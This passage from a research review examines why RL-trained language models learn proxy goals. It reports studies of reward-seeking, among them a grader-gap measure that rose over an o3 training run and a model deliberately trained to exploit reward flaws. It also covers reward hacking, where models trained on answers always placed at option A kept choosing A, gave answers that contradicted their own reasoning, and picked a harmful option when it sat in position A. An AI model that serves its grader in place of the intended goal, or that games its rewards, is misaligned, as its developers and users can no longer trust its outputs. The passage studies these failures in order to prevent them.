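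*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, or here between the trait and what training reinforces. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. They held each attempt's trait scores fixed, which left only selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but how far it moved and the path it took varied between features.

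This is close to the early part of statistical skew, where the first gradient on a spurious feature is proportional to its correlation with the label. It doesn't reproduce the later part. The Price equation describes each step given the current correlation, which can change as the model learns.

### Reward itself as the proxy

One possible proxy goal coincides with the intended one in almost all training: doing whatever earns reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a toy model of when this goal should win. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. The expected reward in an environment is

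z·(reward when reward-seeking) + (1 − z)·(reward otherwise),

where z is the share of reward-seeking attempts. Both kinds of attempt improve with practice, in proportion to how often the model makes them.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it earns more from the start and the alternative does not improve too quickly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough to overtake. Adding environments helps reward-seeking further if it transfers between them, but does not help a trick that works in only one. For example, if practice in one environment counts one tenth as much in every other, and these contributions add up, 100 environments speed up learning by a factor of 10.9. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to win, and the relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

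The kernel models contain a similar effect, and a habit that increases reward in every environment would correspond to a feature with a large singular value. But the conclusion in *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the alternatives. Neither assumption follows from the model.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduced a more general framework, the Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training set-ups and models, and they aim to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

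Measuring whether a model seeks reward is difficult, because in training a reward-seeker can behave exactly like a model with the intended goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created separating situations by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader, the system that assigns reward, prefers one coding style and users or developers prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

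(rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when the grader prefers the opposite),

with the other authority always taking the opposing side. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat and near zero. In two honesty tests, the late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

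In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same growth in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. It doesn't identify the mechanism, since a head start, an advantage in reward and good transfer could each produce a rising gap.

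### Confounded training in language models

Experiments with language models can test the analogy more directly by making two features coincide in training and then separating them in testing. In 2026, researchers did this for 37 features of text, such as language, the presence of code, hedging and deception. In one case they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

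They ran 1,326 such contests and found that a single number for each feature, its strength, predicted most of the outcomes. The difference between two features' strengths estimated how far the classifier would lean toward one of them, in log-odds. When they left out each pair in turn and fitted the strengths to the rest, they predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with a probe, a linear classifier fitted to the model's internal activity.

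The linear theory predicts such a ranking. When there is no minority group, the max-margin classifier follows whichever feature has the larger scale, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. For probes, a feature's strength closely tracked its scale, measured as the average difference the feature made to the internal activity. This relationship was much weaker for fine-tuning, where the features can change. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted a fine-tuned model toward it but hardly affected a probe. For a few pairs, reversing the correlation between the features changed which one won, which a single strength per feature can't explain.

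Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn a different feature instead. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong. People designed the experiments, but AI tools did much of the coding, and no one reviewed it in detail.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models with GRPO on 1,266 of them. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were therefore rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

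They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and was right on about 26% of questions, compared with 67% after training on shuffled answers. Llama 3.1-8B was right on 31%, compared with 82%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same training.

Some models still solved the problem and then gave the wrong letter. Another language model, acting as judge, found that in 66% of cases Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct solution but its final choice was wrong, compared with 6% after shuffled training. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave a rate of 19%. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can represent the invariant feature well while its output follows the background.

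The preference for A also spread to other questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised the share of A answers on general-knowledge questions from about 27% to 77%. On a single prompt with a harmful and an honest option, the same model chose the harmful one 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers restored some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

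Gradient starvation may explain why some larger models resisted the shortcut. GRPO gives no signal when every answer in a group earns the same reward, so when a model already solves nearly every problem, little gradient remains to teach it the shortcut of choosing A. But Llama 3.1-8B can solve most of the problems after ordinary training and still collapsed, so ability alone doesn't determine whether a model resists. The training procedure may also have favoured the shortcut, since in the first stage the models gave only a letter, with no written reasoning.

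### Explanation or analogy

Shortcut theory probably explains misgeneralised goals as well as spurious features, because it predicts many patterns that appear in both. Agents and language models follow the more available of two cues when training never separates them. Early gradients reinforce whatever correlates with reward, and models learn simple policies before complex ones. They are more likely to learn the intended goal when a larger share of training situations separates the cues. Training that seeks out those situations reduces misgeneralisation, just as balancing the groups reduces classifiers' reliance on spurious features.

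The case against is that most of the evidence shows only a resemblance. No experiment described here measured a margin or a weight norm in an agent. When situations that separate the proxy from the intended goal are rare, a proxy policy is nearly optimal whatever the geometry of the data, so geometric skew is not needed to explain why the policy survives. Reward also does not correct confident mistakes the way a label does, and the starting policy can determine which of two goals is learned, whereas the max-margin theorem would rank them the same way from any start. Finally, choosing option A may not count as a goal.

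How much the linear theory explains seems to depend on whether training includes situations that separate the proxy from the intended goal. If it includes none, the theory explains part of what happens, most clearly for probes, because it identifies a measurable property that predicts which of the two is learned. If it includes some, the theory explains why an agent learns the proxy first but not why the agent would keep it. Limited exploration and unfinished training are better candidates for explaining that, and neither has a counterpart in the theorems about classifiers that fit all their data.

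An experiment modelled on Nagarajan and colleagues' work with duplicated images could test this. One group of agents would train on a small set of ordinary levels and a few separating ones. A second group would train on many more distinct ordinary levels, with separating levels sampled at the same rate as in the first group. The second group should rely more on the proxy if geometric skew operates in agents, but the two groups should behave alike if only the share of separating episodes matters.
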